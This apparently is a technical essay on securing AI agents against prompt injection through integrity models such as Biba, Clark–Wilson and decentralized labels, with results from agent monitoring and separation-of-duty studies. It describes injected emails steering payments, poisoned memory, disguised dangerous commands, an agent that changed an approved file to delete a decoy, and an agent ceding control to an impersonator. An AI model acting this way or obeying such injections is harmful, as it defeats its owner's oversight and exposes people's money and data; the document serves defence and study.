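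The monitor blocks some tasks however good the model is. Many of the banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, much as Alice asks her assistant to act on an email. Reading the file taints the context, so the monitor blocks the transaction. Costa and colleagues count this blocking as correct behaviour. They classify 43.8% of the banking tasks as data-dependent, but only 5% of the office tasks.

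One task succeeded unexpectedly. The user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent judged a transaction suspicious because its amount was large. It did not open the variable that held the description, so the context stayed trusted and the monitor allowed the change. The amount was trusted because Costa and colleagues had marked a field as untrusted only if some AgentDojo attack targets it.

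The policies in this evaluation mostly left arguments unchecked, which helped FIDES complete tasks. Girrens and Wang tested a stricter policy in their system, SPA, which writes a complete plan in advance, as CaMeL does, and rejects the plan if untrusted data would reach an argument that needs trusted data. Turning on SPA's confidentiality and integrity checks reduced attack success on AgentDojo to zero, but also reduced the share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. The integrity checks caused most of this drop, because many legitimate tasks, like Alice's, require passing a value from outside into a consequential action. SPA and FIDES differ in too many ways to compare their results directly.

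Narisetty and colleagues object that nearly all the evidence for defences of this type comes from fixed sets of attacks. Older defences that tried to recognise malicious text also did well on fixed sets, but failed when attackers adapted to them. This concern is fair for the policies and the labels, where an attacker could look for gaps. It applies less to the label check itself, because rewording an email doesn't change where it came from.

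### Asking Alice

The monitor doesn't have to refuse a payment outright. It can ask Alice to approve it, which is what many commercial agents already do before any consequential action. Kolluri and colleagues argue that this is the right baseline for judging Biba-style defences, since labels can identify the actions that need no approval. They ran AgentDojo's tasks without attacks and counted how many approvals each agent needed on the tasks it completed. They also built an agent of their own, Prudentia, on top of FIDES. These are their results with OpenAI's o3-mini:

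| Agent | Approvals needed in total | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic with labels, asks only when a check fails | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia does better because its planner is given the labels and policies in advance and can avoid opening variables it doesn't need. It can also ask the user to endorse a text, which relabels the text as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals. With the newer o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES needed 36.8, though Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% versus 75.7%).

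For a single invoice, endorsement and approval each interrupt Alice once. To approve the payment, she needs to check only one amount and one account number, but if she endorses the email, she vouches for everything in it, including any sentence she failed to notice. The experiments assume that people approve every legitimate action and reject every injected one. Kolluri and colleagues recognise that real users start approving requests without looking when they see too many, which is a reason to keep the number low.

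### Memory between sessions

A new context restores the agent's trusted level, but stored notes can contaminate it again. In an example from Girrens and Wang, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and remember its details, and on Tuesday asks it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". If the harness had stored an attacker's account number without its untrusted label, the agent could treat the number as trusted on Tuesday, as with the poisoned memory in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

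In *ClawMMU*, Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) propose a rule that they identify as Biba's low-water-mark policy. Anything the agent derives from stored text has only as much authority as its least trusted input, and the agent may use it only in tasks and sessions where every input is allowed. A summary of an invoice therefore has no more authority than the invoice, even if the agent rewrites the summary many times. ClawMMU also counts the model as an input with the lowest authority, because injected text can steer what it writes. Everything the model writes to memory therefore stays at the lowest level unless the owner raises it. Costa and colleagues, by contrast, treat what a model writes in a trusted context as trusted.

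Biba considered a version of the low-water-mark policy in which objects as well as subjects can drop to a lower level. He rejected it because everything in the system could sink to the lowest level, and because the policy would only make improper changes visible without preventing them. These problems are less serious for an agent's notes, because a note at the lowest level is still readable and ClawMMU checks the note's authority again before anything from it can enter a payment.

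ClawMMU also handles sources that are found to be bad after they are stored. Each stored text has a counter that starts at zero, and each summary records the counters of its sources. If Alice reports an invoice as forged, its counter goes up to one. The next time the agent retrieves an earlier summary of the invoice, the recorded counter no longer matches the current one, and the harness stops relying on the summary's stored label. The harness keeps the current counters outside its backups, so restoring an old backup doesn't make the summary valid again.

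Hu and colleagues have not yet implemented the design, so nobody knows how often it would interrupt its owner. ClawMMU also protects less than FIDES in one respect, because it checks where the important arguments of a tool call came from but usually not what led the model to make the call. An injected sentence could therefore prompt an unwanted payment to an account that Alice had supplied. Standing permissions, such as one to pay the rent every month, are stricter and apply only if no untrusted text has entered the context in which the model proposes the payment.

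SPA keeps stored text away from the planner. On Tuesday, the planner gets only a description of Monday's invoice, and the harness fetches the contents, with their original label, only when the plan runs. With its checks on, SPA retrieved a stored result 89.9% of the time when a later request needed one and it was available. A description is therefore usually enough to find a note, even if the note's label then prevents the agent from acting on it.

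### What the rules assume

Biba's rules suit language models, whose inner workings nobody can fully explain, because the rules can be enforced without knowing how a model turns its context into an output. The harness only has to track what went into the context and what the model proposes to do. A more capable model may find better plans, but it still cannot get the monitor to accept an untrusted account number.

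However, the rules lower a context's integrity whenever it takes in untrusted data, whatever that data contains. An email from a stranger containing only "thanks" would lower the integrity of Alice's context as much as a malicious invoice would. A harness can sometimes recover by regenerating an output from fewer messages, an approach Costa and colleagues mention, but this doesn't help if the task needs the email.

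Biba assumed that someone had already verified that each trusted program behaved properly, and dealt only with keeping outsiders from corrupting it. This assumption also fails for agents, because nobody can verify a language model in this way. Even with only trusted text in its context, the model might misread Alice's request and pay the wrong bill, and the monitor would allow it.

LOMAC could run on a real computer only because Fraser exempted a few programs that had to carry untrusted data into protected files. Alice's assistant needs a similar exemption for a component that can take an account number from a stranger's email and use it in a payment. A designer can mark this component as an exception to Biba's rules, but the rules do not specify what it should check before it uses the number.

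## Can Clark–Wilson transactions govern tool calls?

Biba's rules don't specify what a trusted component must check before it uses untrusted data. David Clark and David Wilson addressed this in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), which drew its rules from bookkeeping. Businesses had long prevented fraud and error by letting staff change the accounts only through fixed procedures and by splitting sensitive jobs between several people. Clark and Wilson argued that a lattice of labels could not express these practices. Researchers held a workshop in response that October, recorded in NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, and some argued that lattices could express them.

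Under Clark and Wilson's approach, a stranger's email may influence a payment, provided that an approved program has checked the result.

### Approved procedures

In the model, constrained data items are the records whose integrity the organisation has to protect. For Alice's business, these are the ledger, the list of suppliers with their bank accounts, and the record of open orders. Everything else, including the invoice email, is an unconstrained data item. Only a transformation procedure, a program certified for the purpose, may change constrained data. An integrity verification procedure checks that the constrained data is in a valid state, for example that the ledger balances and agrees with the bank statement.

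Five rules concern certification (C) and four concern enforcement (E):

| Rule | Requirement | In Alice's business |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Verification procedures confirm that constrained data is valid | A monthly check compares the ledger with the bank statement |
| C2 | Every transformation procedure turns valid data into valid data | Someone verifies the code that makes payments |
| C3 | The assignment of procedures to users separates duties | Whoever enters an invoice cannot also authorise its payment |
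| C4 | Every procedure logs enough to reconstruct what it did | The log accepts new entries but no edits |
| C5 | A procedure that takes unconstrained data handles every possible value validly or rejects it | No email, however strange, can corrupt the ledger |
| E1 | Only certified procedures can change constrained data | The assistant has no tool for editing the ledger directly |
| E2 | Users can run a procedure only on the data listed for that user and that procedure | The assistant can pay suppliers but not wages |
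| E3 | The system authenticates everyone who runs a procedure | The harness knows which agent made each call |
| E4 | Only a certifier can change the lists, and certifiers cannot run what they certify | The assistant cannot extend its own permissions |

People have to establish the C rules by examining programs and job assignments. The computer enforces the E rules whenever someone tries to run a procedure. Together they support an argument by induction. If the data is valid at the start and every change goes through a procedure that preserves validity, the data is still valid after any number of changes.

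*enclawed* (2026), a security framework for personal AI assistants, rejects Clark–Wilson as its main policy, calling it "overengineered for chat-mediated AI" because every application has to supply its own verification procedures. The objection is fair for an assistant that mostly chats, since a conversation has no equivalent of a balanced ledger. It is weaker for an assistant that makes payments, because a business already keeps records with clear validity conditions.

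### The access triple

Rule E2 relies on a list of triples, which UT Austin's *The Clark-Wilson Model* writes as (user, TP, {CDI set}). TP is a transformation procedure, and the CDI set is the constrained data that the procedure may access when that user runs it. An ordinary permission list would record only that a bookkeeper may change the ledger. A triple also specifies the program, so the bookkeeper can change the ledger by entering an invoice but not by opening the ledger in a text editor.

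Splitting Clark–Wilson's triples of user, procedure and data into two lists, one linking users to procedures and the other linking procedures to data, would lose the limits on which data each user may change with a given procedure. Suppose Alice's assistant may use the pay procedure only for suppliers, and her bookkeeper may use it for wages. With separate lists, the assistant could pay wages too, because it may run the procedure and the procedure may access the payroll account.

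Triples matter most for separation of duty. Nash and Poland, in *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (1990), describe a purchasing department that handles each invoice in three steps. Staff enter it, verify that the goods arrived at the agreed price, and authorise the payment. Real offices are more flexible than a rule that reserves each step for one job title. A purchasing officer with time to spare helps to enter invoices, and a supervisor may verify a complicated one, but the same officer never enters and verifies the same invoice. Nash and Poland therefore propose that a user may perform a transaction on an item only if they are authorised for that type of transaction and have performed no other transaction on that item.

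Labels based on job titles cannot express this rule. If officers may both enter and verify invoices, their label doesn't prevent one officer from doing both to the same invoice. Nash and Poland solve this by attaching a small record to each invoice, with a slot for each type of transaction. When someone completes a step, the system writes that person's identity in that step's slot, and it refuses anyone whose identity already appears in another slot. If the invoice changes, the system can clear the slots so that people have to repeat the steps.

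A harness could keep the same record for agents. It would block an assistant from verifying an invoice the assistant had entered, but let it verify others. The model must not be able to change the record or the triples, as rule E4 requires. In *Agenra* (2026), for example, an agent can propose tool calls but cannot change the policy or issue approvals. A small program whose functions have machine-checked proofs decides whether each call may run.

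### Rule C5 and the invoice

Rule C5 covers the point where the email meets the ledger. Let $s$ be the state of the constrained data, $u$ an unconstrained input, and $V(s)$ the statement that $s$ is valid. The pay procedure returns a new state, or returns $s$ unchanged if it rejects the input. C5 requires

$$\forall s\ \forall u,\quad V(s) \rightarrow V(\mathrm{pay}(s, u)).$$

Here is a procedure that could meet this requirement:

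1. Read a supplier's name, an amount and an order number from the input. Reject the input if any of them is missing or malformed.
2. Find the supplier in the supplier list, or reject the input.
3. Find the order. Reject the input unless the order is open, belongs to that supplier and is for that amount.
4. Take the account number from the supplier list, make the payment, mark the order as paid and update the ledger.

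A certifier can verify this program because every possible input, however cleverly worded, either passes all of the comparisons or fails at least one. An account number in the email has no effect because the program never uses it.

A Biba-style monitor that requires trusted arguments blocks the payment whichever of the four emails Alice's assistant opens. The Clark–Wilson procedure pays the genuine invoice, and it can also pay the one with a request for reference 1147 if someone adds a reference field that accepts only digits. It rejects the invoice for work nobody did because there is no matching order. If the last email leads the model to propose paying someone else, the procedure rejects that too, because the person is not on the supplier list. The drawback is that Alice's assistant can no longer pay a new supplier until someone adds the supplier and the order to her records.

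Nobody can certify a language model in this way, because nobody knows how to produce a proof that covers every possible email. Tests cover only the emails someone tried, and a single failure breaks the rule. Failures are also easy to find. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) told three models to require explicit approval before any dangerous operation on a computer. They permitted 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations and 94.7% of attempts to disguise one, for instance by writing a file path in an unusual form. These figures count a request for confirmation as permission, on the assumption that an agent might grant its own request.

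The model therefore has to stay outside the procedure. It reads the email and proposes a supplier, an amount and an order number. The pay procedure treats this proposal as unconstrained input, as if the attacker had written it, so the ledger stays valid even if the email completely controls the model. Several recent systems separate proposing from acting in the same way. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an agent that passes an invoice to an approver sees only a short summary and a reference number, and cannot turn its own proposals into actions. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent runtime from Amazon whose design assumes that injected text has already taken over the model.

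A procedure can still use a quarantined model's answer if an ordinary program restricts that answer. In one pattern that Eisenach and colleagues describe, a program converts the model's reply about a bug report to "yes", "no" or "unclear", with anything unexpected becoming "unclear". The program can meet C5 because it handles every possible reply, although the answer may still be wrong.

### Filtering only untrusted input

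Certification was too much work for most software. Shankar, Jaeger and Sailer (2006), in *Toward Automated Information-Flow Integrity Verification for Security-Critical Applications*, proposed a weaker version called CW-Lite. They noted that Clark and Wilson required trusted programs to filter all their inputs, although most such programs take untrusted input at only a few places. CW-Lite looks at each interface, meaning each place where a program opens a file or a connection. If information can flow from a program $s_i$ to a trusted program $s$ through interface $I$, then

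$$\mathrm{flow}(s_i, s, I) \wedge \neg\,\mathrm{filter}(s, I) \rightarrow \mathrm{int}(s_i) \ge \mathrm{int}(s),$$

where $\mathrm{int}$ gives a program's integrity level. In other words, Biba's rule applies everywhere except at interfaces that filter their input.

Shankar and colleagues modified SELinux, a security module for Linux, so that a program could have strict permissions by default and wider ones at interfaces its developer had marked as filters. A tool then searched the security policy for ways untrusted data could enter through the strict permissions. They tried this on OpenSSH, a remote-login program. The standard policy let its privileged parts read from a terminal that 200 untrusted process types could write to, although only an unprivileged part needed to read it. After they dealt with log files and excluded some risky programs from the system, 15 questionable permissions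 remained, and OpenSSH needed only three of them.

A harness could use the same arrangement. Alice's request would go straight to the planner, but emails and web pages would have to pass through a marked filter. Some filters could be very simple. Shankar and colleagues point out that a file-copying program doesn't interpret the files it copies, so it may only need to check something like their length. FIDES treats an email similarly when it passes it along in a variable that the planner never opens.

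However, CW-Lite verifies only that a filter is present and leaves its correctness to the developer. If a developer marked a language model that looks for suspicious emails as a filter, the analysis would accept it, even though the model could not meet C5. CW-Lite therefore helps find places where a check is missing, but someone still has to certify the pay procedure.

### A valid payment of the wrong invoice

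A certified procedure can still pay the wrong invoice. *CONTINUITY* (2026), a design for enforcing security rules across several agent components, states, "Integrity is not semantic correctness." Suppose Alice has ordered two batches of paper from one supplier at $500 each, and only the first has arrived. An email asks for payment and quotes the second order number. The model proposes the payment, every comparison in the procedure succeeds, and Alice pays for paper she hasn't received.

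The email can cause this without a hidden instruction. Qu and colleagues call this kind of influence judgment manipulation, and their notion of judgment integrity is meant to rule it out.

If Alice keeps a delivery record as constrained data, a stricter pay procedure would catch this case by requiring that the goods have arrived. But each new check depends on another record, and someone has to keep that record accurate. The supplier list is an especially attractive target because one false entry redirects every later payment to that supplier. Suppose someone sends an email saying that the supplier has changed banks. A procedure for updating the list can check that the new account number is well formed, but nothing in the email or in Alice's records shows whose account it is.

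Clark and Wilson relied on separation of duty to fill such gaps. As Nash and Poland explain, a computer usually can't verify directly that its records match the world. Businesses therefore divide an operation into parts and assign each part to a different person. A false invoice then has to get past both the person who pays and the person who knows what was delivered.

### Approving one exact payment

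Dividing a job helps only if everyone approves the same thing. Nash and Poland describe a sealed hand-held device, the RGL250, that financial institutions used to protect payment instructions. A clerk typed in the instruction. Two officers, one from a "Green" team and one from a "Yellow" team, then viewed the details on the device's screen and approved them. The device used a secret key to compute an eight-digit code from the instruction. The recipient could recompute the code and so detect any change to the important details.

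The clerk did not have to log in, which breaks rule E3. Auditors accepted this because the officers were responsible for checking the clerk's work. For the same reason, a language model can take the clerk's place without being trusted, as long as the approvers check every important detail it enters.

Recent agent systems use cryptographic hashes for a similar purpose. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe a payment protocol from their company, ChainIT. The protocol computes a hash from the payer, payee, destination account, amount, currency, invoice, expiry time and other fields. People approve that hash, and the component that submits the payment recomputes it from the instruction it is about to send. If someone changes the destination account after the first approval, the hash changes and the approval no longer applies. *WeClawArena* (2026), a benchmark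 for agents that work for different people, similarly requires the buyer's, seller's and finance approver's records in a simulated purchase to contain the same transaction number, item, quantity, unit price and approval number.

An approval should also work only once. In *APPA* (2026), each approval covers one exact tool call, and the system uses it up when the call runs. Unlike an endorsement, the approval leaves the data's labels unchanged, so it gives no authority to later calls. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) also ties each action to a unique number and the current policy version.

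Spending limits need further protection because they apply across several payments. In an example from Blackburn and colleagues, an agent proposes two $4,000 payments at once with only $5,000 left in its monthly allowance. If both requests read the balance before either payment goes through, both could succeed. Their protocol reserves the money before authorising a payment, so only one request can proceed. If the bank's reply is lost, the protocol looks up the payment's outcome before retrying, to avoid paying twice.

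These measures ensure that the payment made is the one people approved. Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that an authorised person may still believe a fraudulent invoice and approve it.

### A test of separated roles

Jing's September 2026 study measures what separation of duty adds when an agent can run commands and change files on a Windows computer. A planner drafts each action, and a policy gate allows it, denies it or refers it to a human. An executor runs only what the gate has approved, and an auditor reviews the log. The gate is an ordinary program that applies a file of 17 rules. An agent can submit an action as a structured record with a named operation and full file paths, so the gate doesn't have to interpret a complicated command.

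Jing assumed that the agent itself was hostile, or that an attacker had taken control of it. The benchmark has 313 cases, including legitimate work, openly dangerous operations, disguised ones and attempts to misuse an approval. These are results for the disguised operations and the legitimate work:

| Configuration | Disguised operations that got through | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
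| Agent acts directly | 98.3% | 100% |
| Simple gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 100% |
| Full four-role design | 30.8% | 100% |
| Full design with an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 88.9% |

The four-role design stopped most of the attacks, but nearly a third still succeeded. The sandbox, which limits where a program can write, accounts for the final drop of 23 percentage points in the attack success rate. It also caused all the false refusals, because it allowed access to fewer folders than the gate did.

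The 7.7% figure comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran a relevant subset in the real sandbox, 5 of 66 attacks (7.6%) had an effect. These were not the attacks the simulation had predicted would succeed, so the close match between the two rates is partly a coincidence.

The experiments also show why an approval has to cover exactly what will run. An early version of the system tied each approval only to a description of the action. In two of seven tests, the agent obtained approval for a file, changed its contents and then used the file to delete a decoy. Once the executor checked the file's exact bytes before running it, all seven attempts failed. Another version blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse old approvals. Making each approval valid for a single use raised this to 100%.

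### Are two copies of a model two parties?

The gate in Jing's system is a fixed program, so it can't follow instructions in an email. Other designs use a second language model as the approver. Jing cites a warning from an industry analysis that agents can in effect approve their own requests by routing them through one another. Jing did not test this because collusion between agents was out of scope.

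Suppose one copy of a model enters Alice's invoice and another copy verifies it, and both read the email. If the harness gives them different names, they satisfy Nash and Poland's rule. *ContextNest* (2026), a system for managing the documents that agents read, prevents the author of a version from approving it, and the two copies would satisfy that rule too. But two names don't guarantee two separate parties. The RGL250's manufacturer suggested that small branches give one manager two identities, so that the same person could manage the device and approve payments. Controls outside the device then had to prevent abuse.

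Separation of duty makes fraud harder because a dishonest employee has to find an accomplice. An attacker who emails a prompt injection to two copies of a model doesn't need one, because an injection that succeeds against the first copy may well succeed against the second. Let $p$ be the probability that an injection succeeds against one copy, and $r$ the probability that it also succeeds against the other, given that it succeeded against the first. It succeeds against both with probability $pr$. If $p$ is 10% and the copies fail independently, then $r$ is also 10% and only 1% of injections succeed against both. If an injection that succeeds against one copy nearly always succeeds against the other, $r$ is close to 1 and the second copy adds almost no protection.

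The two copies may still disagree by chance. In Jing's tests, five identical runs of the same model agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model. But an attacker who can send several emails gets several chances to deceive both copies at once.

Using models from different developers should reduce $r$, but perhaps not by much. Jing presented the same 59 disguised operations to three such models. They permitted 53, 56 and all 59, again counting requests for confirmation as permission. Between them, the models refused at most nine different operations, so requiring all three to agree would still have let through at least 50. Invoices might give different results, but these models clearly shared many weaknesses.

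In L3M, Eisenach and colleagues use a model to review some tool calls, but they don't rely on it for security, describing the review as "defence in depth, not a boundary". The reviewer has no tools and checks calls that the system can neither undo nor confine in advance. By default it is a smaller model, or the agent's own model if the user hasn't configured a smaller one. If the reviewer classifies a call as safe and the agent still proceeds, the call runs without a human's approval. One weakness is that the reviewer's input includes the agent's own explanation of the call, which may omit where a value came from.

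*Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) sets out what independent control would require. It identifies who controls each part of a system that an action depends on, including its credentials and the means to update or restore its software. It compares two systems for making bank transfers that have the same number of components. In the first, one party controls every component, so the agent in effect authorises its own transfers. In the second, a separate party controls the final check and the component that posts the transfer. Two copies of a model in Alice's harness resemble the first system if that harness also approves and makes the payment.

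Separate control is still not enough against prompt injection. Alice's assistant and her accountant's assistant could use different models on computers with different owners, and one email could deceive both if both read it. The verifier also needs evidence that the attacker did not write. For example, it could receive only the proposed supplier, amount and order number, and compare them with the order and the delivery record. The attacker might still influence those three values, but could not add an argument for accepting them. An ordinary program can make this comparison, so the verifier doesn't need to be a language model at all. (Some systems apply a similar idea to memory, and require independent parties to confirm a stored note before an agent can rely on it.)

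A change of bank account is harder because Alice's records can't confirm it. Someone could call the supplier on a number Alice already has to get evidence from outside the email. Clark and Wilson's rules can require that call before anyone updates the supplier list, but whoever certifies the procedure must decide whose confirmation is sufficient.

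## Who decides what counts as trusted?

Clark and Wilson took their rules from businesses in which one management decides who may vouch for what. Most defences for agents also assume a single point of view. Costa and colleagues, for example, treat the user's messages, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions as trusted and readable by anyone. That works if Alice built her assistant herself. But suppose the assistant comes from a company that sells bookkeeping software, and can refund her subscription as well as pay her bills. The company has reason to doubt what Alice types about refunds, and Alice has reason to keep her private mail from the company, so no single division between trusted and untrusted text suits them both.

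### Policies with owners

Myers and Liskov (1997), in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*, designed labels for principals who do not trust one another. A label in their model is a set of policies, each with the form *owner: readers*. The owner is a principal whose data went into the value, and the readers are the principals to whom that owner will release it. For example, the label

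$$\{o_1: r_1, r_2;\ \ o_2: r_2, r_3\}$$

has two owners. A principal may read the value only if every owner agrees, so the effective reader set is the intersection of the two lists, which contains only $r_2$. When a program combines two values, the result keeps the policies of both.

Myers and Liskov, in *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model* (2000), give the example of Bob, who prepares his taxes with a program called WebTax. Bob labels his tax data $\{Bob: Bob\}$. Preparer, the firm behind WebTax, labels its private database $\{Preparer: Preparer\}$. Anything WebTax computes from both carries both policies, and no one may read it because the two reader lists have nobody in common. To deliver the finished form, WebTax uses Preparer's authority to remove Preparer's policy, which leaves $\{Bob: Bob\}$. WebTax cannot remove Bob's policy, so it cannot send his data anywhere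 else.

The general rule is that an owner may weaken only its own policies. Write $L_1 \sqsubseteq L_2$ if $L_2$ is at least as restrictive as $L_1$, and let $L_A$ contain a policy with no readers for each principal whose authority the program holds. The program may then change a label from $L_1$ to $L_2$ if

$$L_1 \sqsubseteq L_2 \sqcup L_A.$$

This is also why a label has a separate list for each owner. If it recorded only the intersection of the lists, nobody could tell which owner had imposed which restriction, and no owner could relax its own.

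Some principals can act for others. If $p$ acts for $q$, written $p \succeq q$, then $p$ has all of $q$'s powers. For example, each member of a group acts for the group and can therefore read whatever the group can. The relation is transitive, and adding $p \succeq q$ requires only $q$'s authority, because $p$ loses nothing by it. Replacing policy $I$ with policy $J$ is safe if $J$'s owner is the same as $I$'s or can act for $I$'s owner, and $J$ allows no readers that $I$ didn't, where a policy's readers include anyone who can act for a listed reader.

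In its basic form, the relation delegates all of a principal's powers or none. If Alice's assistant could act for her in this sense, it could release her mail to anyone. Myers and Liskov suggest giving Preparer's authority only to the small routine in WebTax that releases the final form. The equivalent in an agent is to give Alice's authority to a fixed check in the harness and none to the model, whose context may contain a stranger's email.

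### Guarantees about writers

Under the integrity policy $\{o: w_1, w_2\}$, $o$ guarantees that only $w_1$ and $w_2$ have affected the data. Adding writers weakens the guarantee, and a label with no policies guarantees nothing. A variable that requires $\{o: w_1, w_2\}$ accepts a value labelled $\{o: w_1\}$ but rejects one labelled $\{o: w_1, w_3\}$, unless $w_3$ can act for an allowed writer.

When a program combines two values, an owner's guarantee survives only if both values carry one from that owner, and the result lists the writers of both:

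$$\{o: W_1\} \sqcup \{o: W_2\} = \{o: W_1 \cup W_2\}.$$

An owner can endorse data by adding a guarantee of its own or by removing writers from one it has already given. This doesn't affect other owners unless they trust the endorser to act for them.

### Labels for the invoice agent

Six principals matter when Alice's assistant pays a bill:

- $A$ is Alice, the user.
- $D$ is the developer, the bookkeeping company.
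- $M$ is the model provider, which runs the language model on its own servers.
- $T$ is the tool provider, which wrote the tools that read mail and supplier records.
- $W$ is the website operator, here the webmail service that stores Alice's mail.
- $S$ is the author of posted content, here whoever sent the email.

Here is one reasonable set of labels, with integrity guarantees from Alice's point of view. The system prompt is the developer's standing instructions to the model.

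| Text | Confidentiality | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | $\{D: D, M\}$ | $\{A: D\}$ |
| Alice's request | $\{A: A, M\}$ | $\{A: A\}$ |
| Description of the mail tool | $\{\,\}$ | $\{A: T\}$ |
| Tool result: a supplier's entry in Alice's records | $\{A: A, M\}$ | $\{A: A, T\}$ |
| The email | $\{A: A, M\}$ | $\{A: S, T, W\}$ |

The model provider has to be a reader of everything private, because the harness sends the whole context to its servers. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) puts those servers in a separate trust zone, since data sent there leaves the user's control. Although Alice wrote the supplier's entry, the tool provider also counts as a writer of it, because a faulty or malicious tool could alter it. Myers and Liskov handle this by giving each function an integrity label and joining it with the label of anything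 the function computes.

Suppose the model now writes a reply after reading all five texts. Its labels are

$$\{D: D, M;\ \ A: A, M\} \quad\text{and}\quad \{A: A, D, M, S, T, W\}.$$

$M$ is the only reader on both confidentiality lists, so the model provider may read the reply but Alice and the developer may not. For Alice to see the answer, the developer has to relax its own policy, as Preparer did. Preparer could accept that each tax form reveals a little about its database, provided it charged more for the form than the information was worth. A developer similarly judges how much of the system prompt its assistant's answers may reveal.

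The integrity label lists all six principals. Alice's payment tool might require $\{A: A, D, M, T, W\}$, which allows influence from everyone except the sender. A proposed payment meets that requirement only until the assistant opens the email, so the result for the invoice is the same as under Biba's rules.

Naming the writers gives Alice a choice that the label $\mathbf{U}$ did not. She could add one supplier she has dealt with for years to the payment tool's list, so that supplier's emails can lead to payments while emails from strangers still cannot. She would be relying on the supplier's honesty and on nobody having broken into its mail account.

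### Refunds and private mail

A refund comes out of the developer's money, so the developer sets the refund tool's requirement, say $\{D: D, M, T\}$. The developer labels Alice's messages $\{D: A\}$. If she writes that she cancelled last month and is owed $40, she counts as a writer of any refund the model then proposes, and the monitor refuses it because the requirement doesn't list her. Her rent payment still goes through, because the payment tool checks Alice's guarantees and not the developer's.

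With only two labels, one of these tools would behave wrongly, because trusting Alice's messages would let her obtain a refund by claiming to be owed one, while treating them as untrusted would prevent her from paying her rent. If labels have owners, the developer can endorse a refund once an ordinary program finds the cancellation in the company's records, and the endorsement has no effect on Alice's bank account.

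In the conflict over mail, Alice's policy restricts the developer. Suppose the developer wants to keep transcripts to improve its product. The transcript file is an output channel that $D$ can read, but Alice's policy on her mail lists only $A$ and $M$ as readers. The developer can't relax that policy because it belongs to Alice, so the harness should refuse to write the file until she agrees.

However, the developer usually wrote the harness and may also run it. Myers and Liskov assume that every principal trusts the computer that enforces the labels, and they point out that if Bob completely controlled the machine running WebTax, he could steal the database. Similarly, Alice's policy can protect her mail from the developer's mistakes, but not from a developer who reads it from its own server. For protection against the developer itself, someone else would have to run the harness, or at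 least be able to verify what it does.

### When trust itself is data

The decentralized label model takes the acts-for relation as given. Arden, Liu and Myers, in *Flow-Limited Authorization* (2015), showed what can go wrong when principals can change it. In their example, the company Acme labels its trade secrets $\{Acme: Emp\}$, where $Emp$ is the group of employees. Only Acme should be able to release the secrets. But Bob, a member of $Emp$, can declare that a competitor, Rival, acts for him. By transitivity, Rival then acts for $Emp$ too, so Acme's own system permits Rival to read the secrets. They call this the delegation loophole.

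Revoking trust causes a different problem. While Bob still works at Acme, he can copy its client list into a variable labelled $\{Acme: Bob\}$. The original model allows this because the new label has fewer readers. If Acme later fires Bob and removes him from $Emp$, he loses access to the original list but keeps access to the copy. Checking who trusts whom can also leak information. If a program queries another computer about a trust relationship only when a secret condition is true, the query reveals the secret to that computer.

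Arden and colleagues solve the problem by treating each trust relationship as data, with its own limits on who may influence it and who may learn of it. They also merge principals and labels into one system, in which $p^{\rightarrow}$ stands for $p$'s authority over confidentiality and $p^{\leftarrow}$ for its authority over integrity. Their central condition, robust authorization, requires that attackers can neither influence authorization decisions nor learn confidential trust relationships. They used the Coq proof checker to prove that their rules enforce it. *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (Arden, Gollamudi and colleagues, 2021) later addressed programs that compute at run time who has authority.

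The delegation loophole can arise through an agent's address book. Suppose Alice lets her assistant act on emails from her contacts, and one of them, a supplier, writes, "Please add Ray, our new accounts manager, to your contacts." If the assistant adds him, the supplier has in effect chosen a new trusted writer for Alice. Under flow-limited authorization, Ray's entry would be labeled with the supplier as a writer, so a payment that required Alice to have chosen the contact herself could not rely on it.

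### One context, many owners

WebTax keeps Bob's data and Preparer's database in separate variables, and their policies combine only where the program combines the data. An agent's context is more like a single variable with one label for everything in it. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, deciding which parts of the context to label separately is an open problem.

This gets worse when the data has more owners. Suppose Alice's accountant, $C$, has shared a confidential note with her under the policy $\{C: A, C, M\}$, and the assistant reads it in the same session as the invoice. Alice then asks the assistant to thank the supplier. She can relax her own policy to let the supplier read the message, but she can't relax the accountant's, so even a two-word reply needs the accountant's permission. The reply's integrity label also gets worse, because it now includes the accountant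 among the writers. The labels are correct, because the model might have put part of the note into the reply, but after reading a few documents from different people, the agent can do little without asking several of them.

### Text can claim any author

The sender of an email can falsely claim to be Alice, and a web page can contain a paragraph formatted like the developer's instructions, so labels have to come from the channel through which a text arrived. In Myers and Liskov's model, a value read from an input channel gets that channel's label, which makes assigning labels to channels critical to security. They warn that when two computers exchange data, a value could lose its restrictions on a round trip if the labels at each end don't match.

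Agents make this mistake in practice. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a test by Shapira and colleagues in which a stranger changed their display name to match the owner's and contacted the agent in a new channel. The agent accepted the stranger as its owner and gave up full control. The stranger had chosen the display name, so it was no evidence of who was writing.

Maiti, a security executive, set up protections for nine agents at a healthcare technology company. The harness there attaches a record of the sender, channel and time to each incoming message, and instructs the model to trust only that record. This prevents the simplest impersonation, but Maiti calls it part of the most brittle of the system's four layers of defence, because it works only if the model follows the instruction. A monitor outside the model could use the same record to check tool calls even if the model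 did not follow the instruction.

Even when a channel correctly identifies the sender, the sender may not have written everything in the message. A message from Alice's account may contain a paragraph she pasted from a stranger's email, and a forwarded invoice has at least two authors. If the harness labels the whole message $\{A: A\}$, it attributes the stranger's words to Alice. She may have meant to vouch for them, or she may only have wanted a summary.

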